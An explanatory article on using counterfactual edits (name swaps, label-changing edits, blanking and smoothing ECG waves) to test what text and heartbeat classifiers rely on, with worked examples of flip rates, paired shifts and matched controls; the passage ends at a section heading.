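# Counterfactual edits as a test of what sequence classifiers rely on: substituting tokens, adding tokens and flipping labels

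## What a counterfactual edit tests and how the result is scored

A sequence classifier is a model that assigns a label or a score to an ordered input, such as a text, the voltage of a heartbeat over time or a brain recording. It processes the input as a series of tokens, which are units such as a word, a piece of a word or a short stretch of signal. A label is a category, and the task's definition determines which label is correct for an input, regardless of what the model predicts.

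A classifier can score well by relying on the wrong features, and counterfactual edits are one way to detect this. A researcher changes only one feature of an input and compares the model's output before and after. If the output changes, the model relies on that feature.

Suppose a classifier labels film reviews positive or negative, and one actor's name appears almost only in the negative training reviews. The name then predicts the label, although it isn't part of the reviewer's opinion, which the classifier is supposed to judge. Such a feature is called a shortcut. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, created this situation on purpose. They put the name of one actor (the "good" one) into a few positive reviews and the name of another (the "bad" one) into a few negative reviews, about 0.3% of the training set, and trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019,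 to classify the reviews. They then swapped names in the test reviews without changing the opinions. Swapping in the bad actor's name lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 84.1% to 54.3%, and swapping in the good actor's name lowered accuracy on negative reviews from 69.9% to 33.4%.

### Why held-out accuracy does not reveal a shortcut

Developers usually test a classifier by measuring its accuracy on held-out data, examples they keep out of training. Most often they split one collection at random, so the held-out data has the same accidental regularities as the training data, as *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) pointed out. If an actor's name appears mostly in negative reviews in the training data, it does in the held-out data too, and a model that relies on the name classifies those reviews correctly.

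As a toy example, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A network could solve this by shape, by location, or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three rules also work on new pictures from the same source, so testing on more of those pictures would never reveal which rule the network used. The network had learned location, so it did no better than guessing on pictures where location no longer matched the category.

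A model that relies more on a shortcut can have the higher held-out accuracy. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) put Morgan Freeman's name mostly into positive training reviews and Adam Sandler's mostly into negative ones. They then compared an ordinarily trained classifier with one trained by a method that penalises features whose link to the label varies across parts of the training data. The ordinary classifier had the higher held-out accuracy, 75.5% against 73.3%. But it scored 87.0% on test reviews where the added name agreed with the opinion and 57.4% where the name conflicted with it, while the penalised classifier scored 72.6% and 67.1%. Part of the ordinary classifier's lead was genuine, since it also did better on unmodified reviews (75.9% against 71.6%). A developer who saw only the held-out scores would have picked the ordinary classifier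 and had no reason to suspect that it relied on the names.

### What the prediction ought to do

An edited input, unlike an ordinary new test item, keeps nearly everything from the original input the same. *MindCraft* (2025) gives a minimal example, changing one token to turn "The movie was great" into "The movie was terrible". *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) defines the counterfactual output more generally as the one the model would have produced under the change, with all other outside factors fixed.

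The prediction should change only if the edit changes the correct label. Swapping one actor's name for another is a label-preserving edit because the review is as positive as before, so the prediction should stay the same. Turning "great" into "terrible" is a label-changing edit, so the prediction should change to the new correct label. Ribeiro and colleagues included both kinds in CheckList, their method for testing language classifiers, as "invariance" tests and "directional expectation" tests. The prediction can change or stay the same under either kind of edit, which gives four possible outcomes.

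| | Prediction stays | Prediction changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Edit keeps the correct label** (one actor's name for another) | No sign, in this review, that the label depends on the name | The model relies on something that should not matter |
| **Edit changes the correct label** ("great" becomes "terrible") | The model has missed a change that matters | The model has responded, and correctly if it now predicts the new correct label |

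Two of these outcomes are errors. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) calls a model "fickle" when it changes its prediction although the correct label is the same, and "obstinate" when it keeps its prediction although the correct label has changed. One of the paper's classifiers judged whether two questions were duplicates. It correctly answered yes for two versions of a question about the difference between analog and digital systems. When "digital" was changed to "digitized" in one of them, the classifier made a fickle error by switching to no. When "difference" was changed to "sameness", it made an obstinate error by still answering yes, with 97.6% confidence.

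Chen and colleagues count these errors only on inputs that the model classified correctly before the edit. This restriction matters for the top left cell of the table. A model that is wrong about a review and stays wrong has not changed its prediction, so *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) warns that a low flip rate does not imply high accuracy. For example, a classifier that labels every review positive passes every label-preserving test because its prediction never changes.

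Chen and colleagues saw a milder version of this in practice when they trained BERT, a language model widely used for classification, to withstand synonym swaps on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. After the training, an attacker could find a synonym swap that fooled the model on 11% of inputs, down from 36%. But the share of inputs on which swapping in an antonym wrongly left the prediction unchanged rose from 56% to 63%, which the synonym test alone would not have shown.

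Using the table also requires knowing what the edit did to the correct label, which can be uncertain. The same edit can fall in either row, depending on the task. Inserting random words usually leaves the topic of a text alone but changes whether it is grammatical, as *Sibylvariant Transformations for Robust Text Classification* (2022) notes. Synonym swaps don't always preserve the label either. The survey *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021) reports that many supposedly label-preserving edits either change the label or leave human raters in disagreement about it. In *Double Perturbation*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021) asked people to judge the sentiment of film-review sentences before and after a synonym swap. The judgement stayed the same for 85% of the original test sentences and 71% of sentences the researchers had first altered slightly. When a model's prediction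 changes on one of the remaining sentences, the model may be responding correctly to a change in meaning.

### Flip rate, paired shift and matched control

Let $x_1, \dots, x_N$ be the original inputs and $x'_1, \dots, x'_N$ their edited versions. Write $f(x)$ for the label that the model predicts and $p(y \mid x)$ for the probability it gives to label $y$. The flip rate is the share of edited inputs on which the predicted label differs from the prediction on the original:

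$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x'_i) \neq f(x_i)\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the bracketed condition holds and 0 otherwise. The formula does not include the correct label, so researchers can compute a flip rate on unlabelled inputs. For a label-preserving edit, the ideal flip rate is 0. For a label-changing edit in a two-label task, a model that classified every original correctly should flip every time.

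Papers define a flip differently, so flip rates are hard to compare unless their definitions are given. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) counts a flip only when a right answer becomes wrong, which gives a smaller number from the same data than counting every changed answer.

The paired shift uses probabilities. It is the model's probability for a given label after the edit minus its probability before, averaged over inputs:

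$$S_y = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[p(y \mid x'_i) - p(y \mid x_i)\right]$$

The size of the paired shift does not determine whether the prediction flips. An edit that lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.95 to 0.70 produces a shift of −0.25 without flipping the prediction, while an edit that lowers it from 0.52 to 0.48 flips the prediction with a shift of only −0.04. Paired shift can therefore detect effects on the output that are too weak to change the label.

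A weakness of this score is that positive and negative shifts cancel in the average, so the result depends on the choice of $y$. If a name pushes every review towards "negative", the average shows a clear shift when $y$ is "negative" throughout. If $y$ is instead the correct label of each review, the push counts as a loss on positive reviews and a gain on negative ones, and the average may be near zero. The result also depends on the number of inputs. Zhang and colleagues used this score to measure the effect of replacing "actor" with "actress" in a sentence about a film. The average shift in positive sentiment was below zero on the only two suitable sentences in their test set, but above zero on 141,780 similar sentences that they generated.

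Neither score separates the suspected feature from the disturbance that comes with any edit. A new name may break into more tokens than the old one, or fit its sentence less well; anything an edit alters besides its target is an off-target change. A matched control is an edit of the same size and kind that leaves the suspected feature alone. The quantity of interest is then the difference between the two flip rates:

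$$F_{\text{excess}} = F_{\text{edit}} - F_{\text{control}}$$

The same subtraction works for paired shifts. For film reviews, Eshuijs and colleagues drew random names from a list of common ones, matching the bad actor's name in length and gender. In one of their models, accuracy on positive reviews was 83.1% with the random names and 63.5% with the bad actor's name. Both versions of each review contain a substitute name, so the gap of roughly 20 points comes from what the model had learned about that actor. On negative reviews, the bad actor's name raised accuracy from 72.2% to 88.8%. On a test set with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, the two effects would lower overall accuracy by only about 1.5 points.

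### A worked example

Suppose a classifier gets 180 of 200 reviews right. A researcher then swaps the actor's name in each review, and the classifier gets 178 right, so accuracy falls from 90% to 89%. The table below compares the results for each review before and after the swap.

| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right before** | 166 | 14 | 180 |
| **Wrong before** | 12 | 8 | 20 |
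| **Total** | 178 | 22 | 200 |

Fourteen reviews went from right to wrong and twelve from wrong to right. Accuracy registers only the difference between them, two reviews, or 1 point. The flip rate registers the sum, 26 reviews out of 200, or 13%. *TIVS* (2026) states both relations as identities. With $n_{rw}$ for the number of answers that go from right to wrong and $n_{wr}$ for the number that go from wrong to right,

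$$N \times (\text{change in accuracy}) = n_{wr} - n_{rw}, \qquad N \times F = n_{rw} + n_{wr}$$

The relation for $F$ holds only when there are two labels and the edit preserves the correct one, because every flip then turns a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right. With three or more labels, a model can also switch from one wrong answer to another, which raises the flip rate without changing correctness. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) calls the difference "net change" and the sum "churn". Under the narrower definition in *Fragile Reasoning*, the example has 14 flips instead of 26.

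Totals of 180 and 178 right answers are consistent with any flip rate from 1% to 21%. The number of flips could be as low as 2, if two right answers became wrong and no other answer changed, or as high as 42, if all 20 wrong answers became right and 22 of the right ones became wrong.

Suppose that a matched control, a swap to a name with no link to either label, flips 10 of the 200 reviews, or 5%. The researcher can then attribute 8 points of the 13% flip rate to the suspected name. This difference between the rates does not identify particular reviews. Between 16 and 26 reviews flip under the suspected name but not under the control, depending on how far the two sets of flips overlap. The sample size also limits precision, since with 200 reviews a flip rate of 13% has a 95% margin of error of nearly 5 points either way.

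Real results show the same pattern as the invented numbers. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes a tool from IBM Research that makes small changes to text while keeping its meaning, and previews results on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. A model that picks one of several answers is a classifier with the answers as its labels. One edit swaps a word for a commonly confused one, such as "off" for "of". When asked which option is not a form of precipitation, one model correctly chose wind before the swap and snow after it. The edit's net effect on accuracy was near zero for every model, yet about fifty of each model's answers changed. Averaged over the study, accuracy on the 1,172 questions fell by 0.85 points, or about ten questions.

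Tran does not name the models or give a matched control for this edit, so the fifty changes are evidence of general instability, not of particular trouble with confusable words. They also show that a mean can hide many individual changes. If the fifty come from the full set of questions and each one changed whether the answer was right, a net loss of ten correct answers would mean that about thirty answers became wrong and twenty became right.

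Many language models choose their answers partly at random, so the same question can get different answers without any edit. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put meaningless made-up words in front of exam questions and asked each question many times, with and without the extra words. They then subtracted the change they estimated would arise from repeated sampling alone. For gpt-4.1 on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, average accuracy did not change, but after the subtraction the chance of a right answer on a single question still moved up or down by 4.3 points on average. Resampling accounts for the model's own randomness, but a matched control is still needed to account for the disturbance that any edit causes.

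### Removing a feature and adding it

An edit can take a feature out of an input or put it in, and these answer different questions. Removal tests whether the output needs the feature. Addition tests whether the feature is enough to produce the output. Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, express both as probabilities. In simplified notation, for a feature $a$ and a predicted label $y$:

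$$\text{necessity} = P\left(f(x \text{ without } a) \neq y \mid x \text{ has } a,\ f(x) = y\right)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = P\left(f(x \text{ with } a) = y \mid x \text{ lacks } a,\ f(x) \neq y\right)$$

If a researcher removes the bad actor's name from a scathing review, the classifier will probably still predict "negative", because the insults remain. A removal test on such reviews would suggest that the name does not matter. But if adding the name to a mildly favourable review turns the prediction negative, the name alone was enough to change it. Removal alone can miss shortcuts because they often appear alongside genuine evidence for the same label. Replacing one name with another is both a removal and an addition, so the result may come from losing the old name or gaining the new one. Replacing a neutral random name with the suspected one is closer to a pure addition.

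High necessity is sometimes appropriate. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, apply necessity and sufficiency to the correct label instead of the model's prediction. The film title "Titanic" is neither necessary nor sufficient for a positive label, so a prediction that changes with the title is a mistake. Removing the word "not", however, often reverses what a sentence means, and a good classifier has to respond. Joshi and colleagues therefore object to treating any dependence on such a word as undesirable. A classifier that predicts "negative" whenever "not" appears is still at fault, but only a test of sufficiency can expose that.

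Balkır and colleagues make a similar point about hate speech. In "I hate women", the word "women" should be necessary for the hate speech label, since "I hate oranges" is not hate speech, but it should be far from sufficient. If it is sufficient, the classifier will flag harmless sentences that mention women.

Deleting a word can also produce an out-of-distribution input, one unlike anything in the model's training data. The output may then reflect the strangeness of the text rather than the absence of the word. To avoid this, Balkır and colleagues had a language model fill the gap with plausible wording.

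### Three procedures with the name "label flipping"

The "flip" in "flip rate" is a change in the model's prediction. "Label flipping" usually means something else, and researchers use the term for three procedures that have little in common.

One type of counterfactual edit, the label-changing edit, changes the correct label, so the model's prediction should change too. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) uses the term for edits that make a true claim false. *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (2020) uses about 2,500 film reviews that paid workers revised as little as possible to make the opposite label correct. Label-changing edits should be scored separately because pooling them with other edits can hide how the model performs on them. For a Spanish test set, the paper on numerical claims pooled 553 edits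 that made a true claim false with 5,578 edits to claims that were already false. Training on edited claims raised accuracy on the newly false claims from 73.7% to 97.1%, but the pooled figure rose by only 2.45 points.

Another procedure applies to language models that learn a task from a few labelled examples in the prompt, the text a user gives them. The researcher swaps the labels on those examples, so that favourable reviews are labelled "negative" and unfavourable ones "positive", but does not change the review to be classified or the model's parameters. The test measures whether the model's answer matches the swapped labels or the word meanings it had already learned. Which answer counts as correct depends on how the researcher has defined the task.

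Permuting training labels means shuffling them among the training examples before training a new model, which breaks any real link between input and label. Comparing this model's score with that of a model trained on the true labels shows how much the training procedure can achieve without that link. The comparison is between two different models, so it cannot show which words either of them relies on.

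### The model's response and the world

*Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) describes counterfactual data as data that arose under a different state of the world. Swapping a name in a review does not produce such data. If Morgan Freeman had really starred in the film, the film would have been different, the reviewer might have liked it more, and the whole review might have read differently. The edit changes only the name, so the result may be a review that no one would have written.

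This is an advantage when testing a classifier. Names and opinions can appear together in real reviews for reasons outside the text; Joshi and colleagues give the example of search engines that return positive reviews for famous films. The edit breaks that connection, so any change in the output comes from how the model handles the altered text. The result is therefore evidence only about the model. Eshuijs and colleagues chose their good and bad actors arbitrarily, so the fall from 84.1% to 54.3% is not evidence about the quality of those actors' films.

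## Blanking parts of a heartbeat recording

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity as voltage over time. The standard version uses ten electrodes on the chest and limbs to produce twelve traces, known as leads, which show the same heartbeats from different angles. A normal beat starts with the P wave, a small bump that appears as the electrical signal spreads through the atria, the heart's upper chambers. The QRS complex comes next. It is a sharp spike that appears as the signal spreads through the ventricles, the lower chambers, and its highest point is the R peak. The beat ends with the T wave, a broader bump that appears as the ventricles recover. In atrial fibrillation, the atria fire in an uncoordinated way. Doctors recognise it by the absence of P waves and the irregular time between R peaks. Bender, Gemke and colleagues (2023) point out in *Benchmarking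 the Impact of Noise on Deep Learning-based Classification of Atrial Fibrillation* that small ripples known as fibrillatory waves can appear where the P wave would be and look like one.

The parts of a heartbeat recording have known positions and meanings, so a researcher can blank one and check whether a classifier's output changes as medical knowledge predicts.

### An early case: classifying sex

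Hicks, Isaksen and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining deep neural networks for knowledge discovery in electrocardiogram analysis*, trained a network to classify a person's sex from an ECG, a task cardiologists find nearly impossible. They trained it on data from a Danish study of 8,939 people and tested it on data from another of 6,667. Its input was a single representative beat, 1.2 seconds long, built from all the beats in a ten-second recording. To blank a wave, they replaced it with a straight line from its start to its end, separately in each lead.

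| Part blanked | Accuracy on sex |
|---|---|
| None | 88.8% |
| P wave | 87.5% |
| T wave | 79.8% |
| QRS complex | 62.4% |

Women made up 51.2% of the test group, so a classifier that always predicted "female" would score 51.2%. Blanking the QRS complex cut the network's lead over that score from 38 points to about 11. Dependence on the QRS complex makes medical sense, since it is shorter in women on average. The loss of 9 points without the T wave is harder to interpret. Women also tend to have a longer interval between the start of the QRS complex and the end of the T wave, so the network may have used the T wave to estimate that interval. But Hicks and colleagues did not blank an equally long stretch elsewhere, so flattening any part of the beat might have caused some of the same loss.

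They also trained networks to measure features of the ECG, where it is known in advance which parts of the recording matter. The PR interval, for example, runs from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex, so a network that measures it must depend on the P wave. As expected, blanking the P wave raised the average error from 2.7 to 33 milliseconds, while blanking the T wave raised it only to 3.8.

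However, an error of 33 milliseconds is larger than the 17.6 milliseconds that would result from giving everyone the population average. The height of the T wave is a clearer example. Blanking the T wave raised the error from 6 to 339 microvolts, while guessing the average would give an error of 129. The median T wave in the test group was 327 microvolts high, so the error is about what the network would make by reporting a height near zero for everyone, which would be an accurate measurement of the edited trace. The network may therefore be treating a blanked wave as a wave of zero height rather than as missing data. This matters a great deal for atrial fibrillation, where a missing P wave is itself a sign of the disease.

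### Atrial fibrillation and the control of equal duration

Mishra, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *A Fast and Generalizable Deep Neural Network*, included the control missing from the earlier experiment. They trained a network on 67,432 ECGs to distinguish atrial fibrillation from everything else, then tested the effect of blanking parts of 20,000 ECGs from other sources, 1,308 of them with atrial fibrillation.

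Software located the R peaks in one lead. The researchers then marked an interval for the P wave, the QRS complex or the T wave at a fixed distance from each R peak. They used fixed distances because a recording with fibrillation has no P wave to locate, although the place where it would fall is still well defined. They blanked the chosen interval in every beat and all twelve leads at once. For the control, they blanked the same total duration at random positions.

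Their main score was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (ROC–AUC, or AUC). It equals the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen recording with fibrillation a higher score than a randomly chosen recording without it. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and an AUC of 1 means that every recording with fibrillation scores higher than every recording without it. They also reported sensitivity, the share of fibrillation recordings that the network flags by giving them a score of at least 0.5. In the table, "excess" is the loss minus the control's loss.

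| Part blanked | AUC | Loss | Excess | Sensitivity | Loss | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.975 | | | 0.871 | | |
| P-wave interval | 0.707 | 0.268 | 0.254 | 0.196 | 0.674 | 0.564 |
| QRS complex | 0.726 | 0.250 | 0.236 | 0.063 | 0.808 | 0.698 |
| T wave | 0.956 | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.606 | 0.264 | 0.154 |
| Random positions (control) | 0.962 | 0.014 | | 0.761 | 0.110 | |

Mishra and colleagues describe the effect of blanking the P-wave interval as roughly twenty times that of the control. This is true of AUC, but for sensitivity the ratio is only about six. AUC depends only on how the recordings rank against each other, so it doesn't change if every score falls but the order stays the same. Sensitivity falls when the scores of fibrillation recordings drop below 0.5. The control, random blanking, hardly disturbed the ranking, but it caused the network to miss about 140 more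 of the 1,308 fibrillation recordings. The AUC ratio is so large because the control's AUC loss is so small. The difference between the two losses is a safer summary, and it is large on both scores.

Which part seems to matter most depends on the score. Blanking the P-wave interval lowered AUC the most, while blanking the QRS complex lowered sensitivity the most, after which the network detected only about 80 of the fibrillation recordings. The T wave looks almost irrelevant by AUC, which the researchers expected because it plays no part in the diagnosis. But blanking it lowered sensitivity more than twice as much as the control did. This may be because fibrillatory waves can continue from one R peak to the next and so overlap the T-wave interval. The blanked durations may also have differed, because all three comparisons use the same control. If the T-wave interval was longer than the stretches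 blanked in the control, some of the extra loss comes from blanking more of the signal.

### What the network was using in the P-wave interval

With the P-wave interval blanked, the network stopped flagging about 880 of the roughly 1,140 fibrillation recordings it had caught. This fall in sensitivity is odd if the network looks for missing P waves, as a cardiologist does. A recording with fibrillation has no P waves, so a flat line in that interval should leave the sign of disease intact or even make it clearer. A normal recording should look more like fibrillation once its P waves are gone. A network that looked for missing P waves would therefore keep flagging the fibrillation recordings and start flagging some normal ones as well.

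So either the blanking removed something the network relied on in those intervals, or the flat stretches themselves lowered its scores. The obvious candidate for something removed is fibrillatory waves, which are a real feature of the disease and would be reasonable to rely on. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the network's behaviour matches the diagnostic criteria, but for the P wave that goes further than their result. They have good evidence that the network depends on the signal in the interval, but much weaker evidence that it detects the absence of a P wave.

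Mishra and colleagues do not report specificity after blanking, which is the share of recordings without fibrillation that the network correctly leaves unflagged. The other two scores only give a range for it. If the network flagged a share $q$ of these recordings, the AUC could be at most $1 - q(1 - 0.196)$. The AUC was 0.707, so $q$ could be at most about 36%, and specificity could have been anywhere from about 64% to 100%. A large fall in specificity would suggest that the network treats a flat interval as a missing P wave, while little change would make that explanation much less likely.

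Blanking the P-wave interval leaves every R peak in place, which preserves irregular spacing, the other sign of fibrillation. Mishra and colleagues mention an early algorithm that used only the spacing of R peaks and reached 94.4% sensitivity and 97.2% specificity, so the blanked recordings probably still contained enough information for a diagnosis. Either the network could not use the spacing without the rest of the beat, or the flat stretches disrupted its classification.

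Blanking the QRS complex does not fully remove the spacing of the beats either, although Mishra and colleagues say that it destroys the irregularity. The flat stretches mark where the R peaks were, and the T waves still follow at their usual delay, so a person could recover much of the rhythm. The result is therefore strong evidence that the classifier relies on the QRS complex, but weaker evidence that it relies on irregular timing. A more direct test of timing would move the beats of a fibrillation recording until they were evenly spaced, without changing their shape.

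### How well the control matches

Blanking random positions matches little besides the duration of the blanked signal. The random positions sometimes land on a P wave or a QRS complex, so some of the control's loss comes from removing the features under test, which makes the excess too small. Another mismatch is probably more important and may make the excess too large. Blanking the P-wave interval damages every beat in the same place, while random blanking leaves some beats intact for the network to use. Part of the excess may therefore come from repeating the damage in every beat rather than from removing P waves.

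The T-wave result is a useful comparison because that edit also alters every beat, in every lead, at a fixed distance from the R peak. Blanking the P-wave interval lowered AUC by 0.249 more and sensitivity by 0.410 more than blanking the T wave did. The sensitivity gap is smaller than the 0.564 measured against random positions, but it is still large. Repeated flat stretches alone cannot explain the result, unless they are much more disruptive just before the QRS complex than after it.

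Flat stretches can lower a classifier's performance by themselves, and longer ones lower it more. *PulseImpute* (2022), a benchmark for filling gaps in heartbeat signals, reports an AUC of 0.949 for classifying rhythm from complete ECGs. Filling brief gaps with a straight line lowered it to 0.927, and filling extended gaps this way lowered it to 0.890.

The level of the flat stretch may matter too. When Mishra and colleagues tested deleting single time points, they set each deleted value to zero. Their preprocessing rescales each recording so that its 1st and 99th percentiles become −1 and 1, which puts zero midway between them. The heart's resting voltage may lie at a different level, and a run of zeros would then begin and end with a small jump. Hicks and colleagues drew straight lines between the two ends of a wave, which avoids such jumps.

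How unfamiliar an edit is to a network also depends on the network's training. Venton, Harris and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of convolutional neural networks to physiological electrocardiogram noise*, tested this by adding noise from body and electrode movement to ECGs. The F1 score, a measure of classification quality with a maximum of 1, fell by up to 0.18 when a network trained on clean recordings classified noisy ones. It fell by less than 0.05 when a network trained on noisy recordings classified clean ones.

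Mishra and colleagues had deliberately damaged some of their training recordings with brief signal drop-outs, missing leads and a filter that removed frequencies above 40 Hz. The training data therefore included flat stretches in recordings with and without fibrillation, so unfamiliarity is less likely to explain the whole result. The blanked recordings were still quite different, because they had a flat stretch before every beat in all twelve leads, while the drop-outs came at arbitrary moments.

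Some edits change a wave's height instead of blanking it, which avoids flat stretches. In *ECG-guided non-invasive estimation of pulmonary congestion in patients with heart failure*, Raghu, Schlesinger and colleagues (2023) generated artificial ECGs and varied the height of one wave at a time. Their network estimated whether a heart failure patient had high pressure in the vessels of the lungs. Raising the P wave changed the network's output most, lowering the QRS complex had a smaller effect, and changing the T wave did very little. This method shows how the output changes across plausible wave heights, but it depends on how realistic the generated ECGs are.

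Another option is to borrow from a real recording. *IMFACT* (Schlegel, Rakuschek and colleagues, 2026) splits a signal into fast and slow components and replaces them one by one with those of a similar signal from another class, until the classifier's prediction changes. The tests used machine vibrations and insect wing beats, so the method's value for ECGs is unknown.

### Letting the network choose what to delete

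Blanking a named wave can only test features that someone has thought of. Mishra and colleagues therefore also ranked the time points by their importance to the network and deleted them in that order. For the ranking they used Integrated Gradients, a method that increases the input gradually from a baseline to its actual value and adds up how strongly the output responds along the way. With a baseline of all zeros, the score of the value $x_i$ is

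$$A_i = x_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i}(\alpha x)\, d\alpha$$

where $g$ is the network's output and $\alpha$ runs from 0 (a blank recording) to 1 (the real one). The researchers ignored the sign of each score and added the scores across the twelve leads, which gave one number per time point. As a control, they deleted points in random order.

| Share of time points deleted | Loss of AUC, highest-scoring first | Loss of AUC, random order |
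|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.072 | 0.010 |
| 50% | 0.314 | 0.032 |

The reported area under the deletion curve is 0.401 for the ranked order and 0.475 for the random one. A lower area means that the ranking better identified the parts of the recording the network relied on. These areas are consistent with curves that stop at 50% deletion. If so, dividing by 0.5 gives an average AUC of about 0.80 for the ranked order and 0.95 for the random one, which is twice the gap between the raw areas.

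Deleting points in random order is a lenient control. The recordings have 500 values per second, so neighbouring points are 2 milliseconds apart and usually have similar voltages. Deleting a random half of them therefore leaves the outline of every wave visible. High-scoring points are more likely to cluster, and if they do, deleting them wipes out whole waves. A fairer control would delete clusters of the same sizes at random places.

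Another limitation is that the formula multiplies by $x_i$, so a point with a value near zero gets a score near zero, however much the network depends on it. Small waves can therefore rank low. This may be why deleting the highest-scoring 10% of points caused a drop of only 0.072, while blanking the P-wave interval caused a drop of 0.268. The two edits remove similar amounts, since P waves take up only slightly more than a tenth of a recording at typical heart rates.

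### Why removing a lead made no difference

Mishra and colleagues also removed whole leads. Removing any one of the twelve changed the AUC by at most 0.0019, and removing lead II changed it by 0.0016. When they kept only lead II, the AUC was still 0.968, compared with 0.978 for all twelve leads on the same recordings. The network could therefore use lead II, and removing it made little difference only because the other leads contained the same information.

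Some of this redundancy is exact because four of the twelve leads (III, aVR, aVL and aVF) are simple combinations of leads I and II, as *The feasibility of early detecting coronary artery disease using deep learning-based algorithm* notes. Lead II is also the sum of leads I and III, so a network can reconstruct it when it is removed. The rest of the redundancy arises because all twelve leads record the same heartbeats. The six chest leads alone gave an AUC of 0.976, and the six limb leads alone gave 0.972. Training on recordings with missing leads probably also taught the network to rely on whichever leads remained.

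Not every lead was as good as lead II: with only lead III, the AUC was 0.779 and the network found just a third of the fibrillation recordings. Removing leads one at a time would not have revealed this difference, because each removal had almost no effect. When several features contain the same information, a researcher has to remove them together or test each one alone.

### Smoothing as an edit

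Blanking removes everything within a stretch of time, whereas smoothing affects the whole recording but removes mainly its fast changes. *Can automated smoothing significantly improve benchmark time series classification algorithms?* (Large, Southam and Bagnall, 2018) describes the moving average as the simplest form of smoothing. It replaces each value with the average of the values in a window around it.

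The effect on a wave of frequency $f$ follows from averaging a cosine over a window of width $w$:

$$\frac{1}{w}\int_{t-w/2}^{t+w/2}\cos(2\pi f u)\,du = \frac{\sin(\pi f w)}{\pi f w}\,\cos(2\pi f t)$$

The wave keeps its frequency, and its height changes by the factor $\sin(\pi f w)/(\pi f w)$. For a window of 50 milliseconds ($w = 0.05$ seconds), the factors are:

| Frequency | Factor |
|---|---|
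| 1 Hz | 0.996 |
| 5 Hz | 0.90 |
| 10 Hz | 0.64 |
| 20 Hz | 0 |
| 30 Hz | −0.21 |

A 20 Hz wave completes exactly one cycle within the window, so its high and low halves cancel and the wave disappears. A 30 Hz wave keeps about a fifth of its height but is turned upside down.

*Deep artificial neural network for prediction of atrial fibrillation* (Scagnetto, Barbati and colleagues, 2022) places the T wave mostly between 0 and 10 Hz, the P wave between 5 and 30 Hz and the QRS complex between 8 and 50 Hz. A 50-millisecond average therefore keeps most of the T wave but heavily blunts the QRS complex. Fibrillatory waves usually repeat around four to nine times a second, so they would keep 70% to 94% of their height, and the spacing of the beats would stay readable. If such smoothing caused a fibrillation classifier to fail, the classifier would probably be relying on fast detail, such as the sharpness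 of the QRS complex or electrical noise from muscles.

Smoothing cannot isolate one wave from another because their frequency ranges overlap. A sharp spike also contributes to every frequency, which is why *Unlocking Telemetry Potential* (2024) warns against relying on simple frequency filters to pick out ECG features. Smoothing also changes the shapes of waves. A 50-millisecond average can stretch a 90-millisecond QRS complex to as much as 140 milliseconds, and doctors treat 120 or more as a sign of bundle branch block, a conduction fault. A classifier that labels the smoothed recording abnormal may be responding correctly to the altered shape.

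A stable prediction after smoothing doesn't rule out a shortcut either, since many shortcuts use slow features of the signal. *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* (2023) describes an ECG classifier that, for 44.3% of test samples, relied most on the signal's average voltage, which a moving average leaves almost unchanged. Differences between hospitals can also survive filtering. In *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), a classifier could tell which of two collections an ECG came from with an AUC of 0.949. The AUC was still about 0.90 after a filter kept only frequencies from 0.5 to 40 Hz.

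Several studies have filtered the input of a network that was already trained. *A Monotonicity Constrained Attention Module for Emotion Classification with Limited EEG Data* (2022) did this with recordings of brain activity, removing all frequencies above a cut-off that was lowered in steps. For one person, accuracy dropped noticeably when the cut-off went below 50 Hz but recovered when it went below 30 Hz. Lost information cannot explain this pattern, because the lower cut-off removes more of the signal than the higher one. The partly filtered signal must have disturbed the network in some other way.

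In *A spectral audit framework reveals task-dependent aperiodic reliance across EEG and ECG*, Bindra and Panwar (2026) edited ECGs in roughly the opposite way to smoothing. Slow components of an ECG are generally stronger than fast ones. Bindra and Panwar estimated this decline in each recording and divided it out, which made the fast components relatively stronger without changing the timing of any component. They then tested networks that had been trained on unedited recordings to separate normal from abnormal ECGs. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, would be 0.5 for guessing. The edit reduced it from 0.860 to 0.512 in one network, from 0.866 to 0.508 in another and from 0.860 to 0.538 in a third.

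Bindra and Panwar still found losses of about 0.3 when they compared people of the same sex and similar age. This check mattered because the people with abnormal ECGs were 13 years older on average, so age could have explained the losses. They also ran a sham edit, which broke each recording into its frequencies and put it back together unchanged. It had no effect on these three networks, so the conversion did not cause their losses. But the sham alone lowered the balanced accuracy of BENDR, a network for brain recordings, from 0.781 to 0.500. Without the sham, the researchers would have attributed that drop to the change in frequencies.

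A sham edit controls for less than a matched control does, because the rebuilt recording looks just like the original, while the flattened one looks unlike any ECG the networks were trained on. The near-chance accuracy could mean that the networks relied on the balance between slow and fast components, or that they could not process such a strange signal. Bindra and Panwar call the ECG result a proof of principle, partly because their estimate of the decline fitted ECGs poorly.

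## Masking words and the problem of unfamiliar inputs

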